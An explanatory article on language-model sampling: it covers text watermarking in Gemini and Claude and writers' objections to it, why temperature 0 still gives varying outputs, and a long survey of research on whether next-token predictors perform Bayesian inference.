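Google tested the watermark on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked version. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up share of feedback was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down share was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

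Writers objected to the premise that two similar words are interchangeable. The blogger John Gruber argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing. He also doubts that ratings can measure the loss, because a reader who gets "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better is unlikely to click the thumbs-down button. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* makes a similar complaint about the tests and quotes the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, who accused Anthropic of declaring "words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

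The critics are right that the ratings are too coarse to detect a slightly worse adjective. Gruber also argues that the watermark must make text worse by definition, because it sometimes favours a word other than the model's best choice. But an unmarked model doesn't always pick its best word either. In the example, an ordinary sampler would write "overcast" 40% of the time, and so would the two-candidate watermark, on average over keys. Gruber's objection fits older schemes better, such as the one he describes, in which the software makes every word on a secret "green" list more likely. The 404 Media writer comes closer to the real disagreement, concluding that the problem is AI-generated text itself, with or without a watermark.

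The watermark needs randomness, and a very low temperature leaves little of it. Anthropic warns that several older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Fixing these settings would help to preserve the watermark, but Anthropic introduced the restrictions on Opus 4.7 four months before it explained the method. Open-weight models are harder to watermark because their users can run a sampler that leaves the watermark out.

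### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

The same prompt often gives different text at a temperature of 0, even though the sampler always chooses the most probable token. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* reports that Anthropic said temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its models.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds the second 4 and again gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

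A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and a server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. To keep a chip's processors busy, the software may split each sum into pieces when the batch is small and leave it whole when the batch is large. The order of addition then depends on how many other people are using the service. A different order causes different rounding, which changes the logits only slightly but can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. Once two runs of the same prompt choose different tokens, the model is continuing different texts, and the rest of the output may differ too.

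Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They showed that the changing size of the batch was responsible for the varying results, and that the usual operations in a language model give exactly the same result when the batch is the same. A common explanation had been that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

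In one experiment, Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

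He and colleagues then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. This made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, released a deterministic mode with an average slowdown of about 34%. The developers of vLLM, a similar program, have since added one too.

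Such fixes help people who run their own models. API users depend on the company to enable these fixes, and they can't set the temperature to 0 on models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

This variation also can't be used to estimate the model's probabilities. "New York City" appeared in 0.8% of the Feynman texts, but the two leading tokens must have been almost equally probable where the texts diverged, because a rounding error can't change a greedy choice otherwise. The split between 992 and eight reflects how often rounding in the server's batches put each token ahead.

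## What would make a next-token predictor Bayesian?

Every language model obeys Bayes' rule in a trivial sense. Multiplying its next-token probabilities gives a probability Q for every complete text, and the next-token probabilities are then the conditional probabilities of Q:

Q(next token | prompt) = Q(prompt followed by next token) / Q(prompt)

Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any Q, including the Q of the word-pair table and the Q of a network with random weights. So conditioning on the prompt (claim 2) doesn't distinguish a Bayesian predictor from any other.

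### A latent variable is easy to find

Claim 4 adds a latent source, but this doesn't rule out any model either. Suppose we define the latent source of a text as the complete text. The prior is then Q, and the likelihood of a prompt is 1 if the text starts with it and 0 otherwise. The posterior drops every text that doesn't start with the prompt and rescales the rest. The posterior predictive probability of a token is the share of the remaining probability on texts where that token follows the prompt, which is the model's own next-token probability.

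A predictor could assign heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and afterwards assign 0.7 to whichever side came up last. After a thousand heads followed by one tail, it would give heads a probability of 0.3. Nobody who believed the coin had a fixed bias would make that forecast, but the predictor still passes the test above.

The claim that a predictor is Bayesian becomes testable when the family of sources and the prior are specified. For the two-bias coin, the forecast after heads, heads, tails must be 0.68. Feder and Urbanke call the predictor "informed Bayes" when it knows the family of sources and the prior but not the parameters that generated the current sequence. A predictor that fails the test for one family can pass it for another. For example, the predictor that bets on repeats is exactly right for a process known to repeat its last result 70% of the time.

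### Exchangeable data and de Finetti's theorem

For some data, we can test for Bayesian prediction without naming a prior, by checking whether sequences are exchangeable, meaning that their probability does not depend on the order of their items. Laplace's formula gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and it gives heads, tails, heads the same probability. The predictor that favors repeats gives the first sequence 0.105 and the second 0.045, so its sequences are not exchangeable.

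Around 1930 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of coins. For some prior π over the bias θ, any particular sequence with k heads in n tosses has the probability

P = integral of θ^k (1 - θ)^(n - k) π(dθ)

Under the theorem, we don't have to assume a latent source: if a predictor's forecasts for coin flips are exchangeable, a source and a prior exist, and θ is the long-run share of heads. Conversely, any prior over coins gives exchangeable forecasts, because the probabilities of independent flips multiply to the same result in any order. So if reordering the flips changes the probability a predictor gives them, no prior over coins can explain its forecasts. The theorem also covers richer data, with θ standing for a whole distribution over possible items. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning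 on independent examples corresponds to a Bayesian model of this kind if and only if the language model's sequences are exchangeable.

The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn with one red and one blue ball. Both orders are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, but two reds are impossible. No mixture of coins can produce this pattern, because any coin that can land heads once can land heads twice.

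Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply the theorem to language models and call their main observation "tautological": any sequence model with exchangeable outputs defines a Bayesian model, whatever its architecture. They treat whole documents or question-answer pairs as exchangeable, not tokens, because exchangeable tokens would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same probability. An ordinary transformer is not automatically exchangeable even over whole documents, since it encodes positions. Of the several ways they compared to make it exchangeable, changing the causal mask worked best.

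### Why training favours the posterior predictive

De Finetti's theorem gives no reason why training should produce a Bayesian predictor. The log loss does. Suppose a random process picks a latent source θ for each training text with prior probability π(θ), and the source then generates the text with probabilities P_θ. The network sees only the text. Let c be the text so far and x the next token. The expected loss of a predictor q is

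L(q) = - sum over θ, c and x of π(θ) P_θ(c) P_θ(x | c) ln q(x | c)

The term ln q(x | c) does not contain θ, because the network never sees the source, so we can sum over θ first. Let p(c) be the total probability that a text starts with c, and p(x | c) the overall probability that x comes next. Then

L(q) = sum_c p(c) [ - sum_x p(x | c) ln q(x | c) ]

Each bracket concerns a single context and is lowest when q(x | c) = p(x | c), as with the forecasts for "grey" and "wet". Writing out p(x | c) gives

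p(x | c) = sum_θ π(θ) P_θ(c) P_θ(x | c) / p(c) = sum_θ p(θ | c) P_θ(x | c)

By Bayes' rule, p(θ | c) = π(θ) P_θ(c) / p(c). The posterior predictive is therefore the predictor with the lowest expected log loss.

Counting gives the same result without any formula. In a corpus of a million coin sequences, half from each coin, about 64,000 sequences from the 0.8 coin and 16,000 from the 0.2 coin start with heads, heads, tails. Of these 80,000, about 54,400 continue with heads, a share of 0.68. A network that matches this frequency gives the Bayesian forecast, even though no one programmed coins or priors into it.

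Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, stress that the result does not depend on the architecture and identifies the best function without showing whether a particular network can learn it. Researchers call the learned version amortised inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network learns the computationally intensive inference rule once, during training, and reuses it for every prompt. The rule is useful only for tasks like those in training.

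### Where the conditions fail for GPT

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) places the exact match in the limit of infinite data and capacity. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, estimate the shortfall in finite cases. They study a simplified transformer that gives every example in the prompt equal attention and predicts numbers with squared error. Its error splits into two parts. One is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal Bayesian, and the other, the Bayes gap, measures how far the network is from that ideal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected gap is at most

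m^(-2a/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the network learns, N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, d is the dimension of an example and a measures smoothness. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data. The bound doesn't apply to GPT itself, which falls short of each condition of the derivation:

- **Enough data.** For most long prompts GPT has no frequencies to match, and the derivation doesn't determine how it generalises from similar text.
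- **Enough capacity.** Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and some posteriors take far more calculation than that. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which averages over all computer programs that could have produced the text, is not computable at all.
- **Successful optimisation.** Training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and a low average can hide large errors. If a context makes up one millionth of the training text, a forecast that is worse there by 1 unit of log loss adds only a millionth to the average.
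- **Prompts from the training distribution.** If p(c) is zero, the context c drops out of the loss, so the best predictor could output anything there. In Wakayama and Suzuki's setting, the penalty in the Bayes gap is proportional to the distance between the inputs in training and in use.

Post-training then replaces the log loss on existing text with other objectives. Even if every condition held, no one could calculate the forecast GPT should make, because no one could write down the prior over sources of web text.

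### In-context learning as inference of a hidden concept

Prompts with worked examples rarely look like training text. Given the three lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the most probability to "Polish", even though Wikipedia biographies seldom go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". They often go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a perfect model of the training text would infer the pattern despite this mismatch.

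In their theory, each training document has a latent concept, such as the usual structure of a biography. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and produces a token in each. A predictor must infer the document's concept to continue it well. A prompt consists of independent examples of one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a new line.

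Take the natural log of the ratio between the prompt's probability under a wrong concept and its probability under the right one, and let r be this log ratio divided by the number of examples, n. The posterior odds of the wrong concept equal its prior odds times exp(nr). The information in each example lowers the log ratio, while the unnatural jumps between examples can raise it. If each example lowers it by 1 and each jump raises it by at most 0.4, then r is at most -0.6, and ten examples multiply the odds by at most about 0.0025. Longer examples help because they contain more information per jump.

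Xie and colleagues prove that if the information outweighs the error for every wrong concept, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem covers only the top answer and does not guarantee correct probabilities. It also relies on several assumptions:

- The model fits the training distribution exactly.
- The prompt's concept is one of those in the training text.
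- The delimiter is not much more likely under one concept than another.
- Under the prompt's concept, any hidden state can follow any other, so the prompt is never impossible.

### The synthetic experiment and its critics

To test the theory with real networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each.

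| Network | Log loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

When all training documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. They didn't help either when the model was trained on random transitions, although that text contained every possible pair of tokens. So, at least in this artificial language, the training text had to mix concepts for extra examples to help.

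The same experiment shows limits of the theory. The LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers but was much more accurate on prompts, which a theory that assumes a perfect fit to the documents can't explain. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points across the 24 possible orders of four examples, whereas a predictor that treated the examples as exchangeable would give the same answer for every order.

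Falck and colleagues point out that the theory's Bayesian model treats the prompt as one continuous document, although the examples in the theory's prompts are independent. The assumptions about delimiters make the model behave much like one with independent examples, so the objection weakens the theory's generality more than its conclusion.

New tasks pose the most serious difficulty for the Bayesian account. In the experiment, the transformer failed on concepts absent from its training data. The Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept the model has already learned, which doesn't explain how a model could handle a new one. Xie and colleagues suggest that it might recombine familiar meanings with familiar grammatical operations. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* argues that the Bayesian account falls short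 on compositional tasks, which combine simpler operations. The question is hard to settle for GPT because researchers often can't tell whether a task was in its training data.

Later theories drop some of the original assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) surveys several of these theories, including one that uses information theory to bound the error. Wakayama and Suzuki replace hidden Markov models with a mixture of regression tasks and show that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

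### Training on a chosen prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann et al., 2021) turned the derivation into a practical method. A researcher chooses a prior over functions, and a computer repeatedly draws a function from it, generates a small dataset and hides some of the answers. A transformer trained with log loss learns to predict the hidden answers from the rest of the dataset. It has no position encoding, so the order of the data can't affect its forecasts. Given a real dataset, the trained network outputs a forecast in one run, without computing the posterior over functions.

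Müller and colleagues first tested this prior-data fitted network with Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves that allow the exact forecast to be calculated with a formula. The network's averages and confidence bands were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves unknown, so that no exact formula existed. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other.

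*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes later uses of the method in prediction from tabular data and in causal inference. *Universal priors* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems where the prior is unknown, by training on draws from a prior over priors.

This work proves that a transformer trained with log loss can come very close to a posterior predictive. But the researchers knew the prior, could generate as much data as they needed and tested the network on data from the same prior. OpenAI had none of these advantages when it trained GPT on web text.

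### A posterior over the weights

Claim 3 concerns a different unknown, the network's own weights. A network with a single fixed set of weights could give the exact Bayesian forecast for a coin. Agarwal and colleagues state that their results do not involve a posterior over weights.

Let D be the training corpus, w one setting of all the weights and L(w) its total log loss on D. The probability that w gives to the corpus is exp(-L(w)), so Bayes' rule gives

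p(w | D) = p(w) exp(-L(w)) / Z

where p(w) is a prior over weights and Z makes the posterior integrate to one. A Bayesian prediction averages over all settings:

p(x | c, D) = integral of p(x | c, w) p(w | D) dw

A deployed GPT uses only one setting of the weights w. Suppose two settings fit the corpus equally well and have equal posterior probability, but disagree about an unusual prompt. One gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The average over the posterior is 0.6, but a deployed model gives 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which weights training produced. Averaging the weights themselves would generally not give 0.6 either.

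*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) explains that averaging also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the 0.6 forecast is 0.673, while the average entropy of the two separate forecasts is 0.468. The difference of 0.205 comes from not knowing the right weights, and more training data could reduce it. The forecast of 0.9 alone does not show that the two forecasts disagree.

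### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD changes the weights in small steps, each based on a random batch of data. Different random starting weights can lead to different final networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two ways of finding a network that fits its training data perfectly. The first is to train a network with SGD from random starting weights. The second, a hypothetical method, is to draw weights at random until a network happens to fit. This second method samples from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the distribution of random weights.

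They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment on two-way classification tasks, such as sorting images or film reviews. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a test set, and counted how often SGD found each function. Drawing networks at random would have taken far too long, so they estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which closely approximate wide networks.

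The two sets of probabilities agreed well, even though the Bayesian ones varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Both were higher for simple functions with few test errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because most random weights that fit the data compute simple functions, and that SGD has only smaller effects. A follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), also found close agreement for extremely wide networks, whose posteriors are easier to calculate.

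Other work qualifies the result. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size eventually moves around near an optimum, and with suitable settings this movement approximates a posterior. But *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) notes that ordinary SGD settles into a different distribution from the true posterior, so researchers have to modify the algorithm to match it, for instance by adding noise. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the strong claim that training samples from the posterior is probably false for real networks. Even the version with added noise would need an unrealistically long time to reach the right distribution.

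*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) argues that late in training, SGD samples from a modified posterior that weights the data differently and favours regions the algorithm can easily reach. A later version of the abstract adds the condition that a steady distribution exists.

Extending this result from small classifiers to GPT is a large step, because Mingard and colleagues considered only networks with no training errors. No language model can predict every token of a corpus in which the same words have different continuations. More importantly, even perfect posterior sampling would not establish claim 3, because one training run would yield only one draw from the posterior, such as the network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. A Bayesian prediction requires averaging over many draws.

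### What Bayesian fine-tuning adds

One way to approximate that average is to train several networks from different starting weights and average their forecasts, as *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) describes. Ten networks the size of GPT would cost about ten times as much to train and run as one.

Bayesian fine-tuning takes less compute because it covers only a small part of the weights. It builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a trained model and learns an update to some of its matrices. Each update is the product of two thin matrices. A full update to a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix has about 8.3 million numbers, but a LoRA update of rank 8 needs only 46,080. The Bayesian versions learn a probability distribution over these numbers, draw several updates from it and average the resulting predictions.

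The main benefit is better calibration, since ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task tends to make models overconfident. The distribution and the repeated predictions both require extra computation, so the methods make further simplifications. The earlier method BLoB treats the uncertainty about each number in the update as independent of the others. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) avoids this by learning a flexible distribution over a smaller set of variables that determine the update. Ordinary LoRA is a limiting case of this method. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* also reduces the computation by compressing the space of updates.

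Such a model is partly Bayesian about its weights. The posterior covers the update and the fine-tuning data, but the billions of frozen weights have single fixed values with no stated uncertainty.

### Matching outputs and computing a posterior

The derivation from log loss concerns only a network's outputs (claim 4). Claim 5 requires evidence about the network's internal calculation. Some researchers have looked for latent sources in the internal vectors of language models. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) starts from topic models, which treat the words of a document as exchangeable once its mix of topics is known. If language models infer a latent source, their vectors should contain information about this mix. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) found such information in GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, and it was similar to what a standard topic model extracts from the same texts.

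Finding the posterior in a network's vectors does not show that the network computes it. For the two-bias coin, the posterior is a simple function of the numbers of heads and tails. A researcher could therefore read the 0.8 and 0.2 from the vectors of a network that only counted heads and tails, even if the network never used those probabilities.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, shows that Bayesian computation inside a model does not guarantee Bayesian predictions. Under certain assumptions, attention weights are posterior probabilities over positions in the text, and the weighted sum of the value vectors is a posterior average. This average may still omit information that the prediction needs. For example, one coin is known to be fair, and another is equally likely to have a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads. The average probability is 0.5 for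 both coins, but after each lands heads once, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss should be 0.5 for the first and 0.68 for the second. Chedid therefore divides the excess log loss into a part due to information missing from the internal representation and a part due to the output layers using the available information poorly.

Changing the internal quantities gives stronger evidence than reading them. Suppose a researcher finds the numbers that seem to represent the posterior after heads, heads, tails, and swaps the 0.8 and the 0.2 without changing the prompt. If the network uses them as a posterior, its forecast for heads should fall from 0.68 to 0.32.

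## Do small transformers reach the Bayesian answer where it can be calculated?

Researchers can test the log-loss derivation on text they generate themselves, because they choose the prior and can therefore calculate the correct Bayesian forecast. They draw a new source from that prior for every training sequence, train a small transformer, and compare its forecast at every position with the Bayesian one.

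### What a prior is worth

Feder and Urbanke measure how much higher the transformer's log loss is than that of an ideal Bayesian who uses the true family and prior, in bits (base-2 logarithms). For the two-bias coin after heads, heads, tails, the correct forecast is 0.68. A network that gave 0.70 would lose about 0.001 extra bits on average, and one that gave 0.73 would lose about 0.009.

The researchers trained one two-layer network on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. Each network followed the Bayesian forecast for the biases it was trained on, at every bias and sequence length tested. Both networks then predicted the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on two biases was 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The difference between the two ideal Bayesian predictors was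 2.290 bits, and both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

The two-bias Bayesian has the advantage because it only has to work out which of two coins is being flipped. Its prior already gives the right coin a probability of one half, so its total log loss is at most one bit higher than that of someone who knows the coin. The uniform-prior Bayesian has to keep refining an estimate of the bias. The networks had evidently learned different priors from their training data alone.

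### Structure that helps a Bayesian learn faster

Feder and Urbanke's other sources are Markov chains with up to 64 tokens, in which the next token depends only on the current one. A predictor could learn each chain by counting what follows each token, but the sources have structure that allows faster learning. In the product source, each token stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and each number follows its own chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to estimate two 8 × 8 tables, 128 probabilities in all, instead of one 64 × 64 table with 4,096.

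In a harder version with 16 tokens, the researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so the predictor had to work out from the sequence which labels belonged together. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token in two runs, relative to a predictor that knows the source. Both did worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, which would lose 0.124. Eight-layer networks lost 0.040 bits in both runs, close to the ideal Bayesian predictor's 0.038. The eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

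| Source | Gap measured | Two layers | More layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, fixed labels | Largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| Pairs, reshuffled labels | After 1,024 tokens | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.002 and 0.002 (eight layers) |
| Nothing shared except how uneven the rows are | Largest gap | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) |
| Unknown mixture of three families | After 4 tokens | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.005 and 0.003 (four layers) |

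In the shared-base source, each sequence has its own preference for certain tokens, which affects what follows every token. What follows one token is therefore evidence about what follows the others. Eight-layer networks came within 0.007 bits of the ideal at every length tested up to 64 tokens.

### Four further predictions

A network could closely match the ideal Bayesian on familiar data and still differ from it in many ways, so Feder and Urbanke also gave the trained networks four new tests and calculated what the ideal Bayesian would do in each.

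The most revealing one uses the product source with its 64 labels secretly shuffled. The ideal Bayesian keeps reading each label as the pair it stood for in training and keeps fitting two separate chains, which no longer exist. Its excess loss approaches a limit that depends on the entropies H of the test source:

R = H(U' | U) + H(V' | V) - H(U', V' | U, V)

Here U and V are the two numbers as the Bayesian reads them, and U' and V' are the next two. In one setting the limit is 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian's excess loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. An excess loss of 2.3 bits means giving the right token about a fifth of its true probability, on geometric average. A predictor that counted which label follows which would eventually predict well despite the shuffle. The transformer did about as badly as the Bayesian, which is better evidence for claim 4 than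 agreement on an easy source.

In another test, the source changed after 256 tokens. The losses from the two chains add up, so changing both should raise the loss twice as much as changing one. Doubling the increase from one change gives 0.345 bits, and the measured increase from changing both was 0.350 bits. Any predictor that treats the chains separately and alike would show this doubling, but the transformer's loss also rose and fell after the change much as the Bayesian predictor's did.

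The remaining tests concern what a network can infer about which tokens follow a given token. When a token appears for the first time in the shared-base source, the Bayesian predictor uses what followed other tokens. The eight-layer networks came within 0.015 bits of this forecast at every setting. When a token reappears, what followed it before may help predict what comes next. In one setting, using the order of the tokens improved the Bayesian forecast by 0.262 bits after 64 tokens and the transformer's by 0.263. Neither forecast improved where order carried no information.

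The largest network had 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke state that matching the Bayesian predictor's loss does not show that a network computes a posterior.

### Secret mappings and hidden states

Agarwal and colleagues used tasks with too many possible sources for any network to memorise. In one, each sequence comes from a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols to 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings. The prompt gives input-output pairs one at a time, and the network must predict the output for a new input. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so each should get a probability of 0.2. The entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's predictions was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average.

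This result is easier to achieve than the number of mappings suggests. A network could get the exact Bayesian answer by dividing the probability equally among the unused outputs, without representing any complete mapping.

Their other main task uses hidden Markov models, where the Bayesian has to track a changing state. For example, a dealer might hold the 0.2 and 0.8 coins and swap them with probability 0.1 after each toss. After one head, the probability that the dealer used the 0.8 coin is 0.8. Allowing for a swap, the probability that the next toss uses it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The forecast for heads is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

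Agarwal and colleagues' models have five states and five symbols, with new probabilities for every sequence, but each prompt starts with a header that encodes these probabilities. In the coin example, the header would give the network both biases and the swap rate, so it would only have to infer which coin is in use. Feder and Urbanke's networks also had to learn the unknown parameters from the tokens.

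The paper also describes the training target inconsistently, as the next symbol in one place and as the posterior over hidden states in another. If the target was the posterior, the experiment is weaker evidence of what next-token prediction produces by itself.

The network trained on sequences with 20 predictions. The table shows the average entropy error, in bits, for this network and for a version without attention in the top two layers.

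| Length of test sequence | Full transformer | No attention in top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The full network's error rose smoothly, with no jump at position 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned a repeatable rule rather than a calculation for exactly 20 steps. But its error was nearly 400 times as large at length 50 as at length 20, whereas the true updating rule works equally well at any length. The late attention layers were almost unnecessary at the training length but essential beyond it.

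In the mapping task, removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. Ablations like these show which parts a network needs, but not what those parts compute.

### Different architectures on the same tasks

The derivation from log loss applies to any architecture, so Agarwal and colleagues also trained three other designs. One was Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it in a way that depends on each token. Another was an MLP, a plain feed-forward network without attention. A third task tested recall by listing 16 pairs in the prompt and requiring the network to give the partner of a chosen item.

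| Architecture | Mapping task, error in bits | Hidden-state task, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The transformer was the only design that did well on all three tasks, but on the hidden-state task Mamba's error was half the transformer's 0.049. The transformer's error was also about 650 times the 0.000075 in the previous table, which came from a network tuned for that task. The ranking may depend on the task and training, since LSTMs did better than transformers on prompts in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

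### How exact is "exact"?

Agarwal and colleagues' networks approximate the exact posterior very closely, although the paper describes them as reproducing it. In the mapping task, for example, outputs that have already been used should have a probability of zero, which softmax can't produce. Matching entropies is a weak check, because a forecast of 0.68 for heads has the same entropy as a forecast of 0.32, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. The average KL divergence was about 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping task and about 0.0001 nats for hidden states.

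Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, explain why a transformer with a fixed number of layers would only approximate the correct forecast. They studied Gaussian processes, where calculating that forecast requires solving a system of linear equations. They chose weights by hand so that each attention layer performs one step of an iterative solver, which starts from zero and corrects its estimate using the remaining errors. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers but never reaches zero. The networks they trained also became more accurate with depth.

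The same construction is relevant to claim 5 because it computes the mean and variance of the Bayesian forecast without representing a posterior over curves.

### Reading a posterior from a network's vectors

Researchers often look for a posterior inside a network with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector, using fixed weights. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models and fitted probes to the correct posteriors.

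Their best-known example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states. A posterior over three states is a point in a triangle where each corner means certainty about one state, and the points an observer can reach form a fractal. The probe recovered this fractal from the final 64-number vectors, including on the 80% of the data not used to fit the probe. When the researchers randomly reassigned the posteriors to different prompts, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

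However, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that the posterior in Mess3 is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. A linear probe therefore can't distinguish the posterior from the next-token probabilities in Mess3.

Shai and colleagues' other process avoids this problem. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can have any of 36 posteriors, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. A good predictor still has to distinguish them because they lead to different forecasts later. The probe couldn't recover all 36 from any single layer, but it could from the layers combined. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true posteriors (R² = 0.95, where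 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31).

The network therefore kept information about the posterior that it didn't need for its immediate forecast. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it uses this information to perform Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the same process perfectly with no linear representation of the posterior, so the absence of such a representation would not refute claim 5.

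*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) repeats the test on more realistic text with eight hidden states. A probe recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's posterior. A control model trained on the same states equally often could also estimate the current state after enough tokens, because by then the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one state. Probes are therefore most informative while the evidence is still ambiguous.

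### Changing the posterior inside a network

Balcells and colleagues went further and altered the apparent posterior, much like swapping the 0.8 and 0.2 in the coin example. They used six open language models that had not been trained for the task. Each prompt was 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Probes recovered the posterior with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

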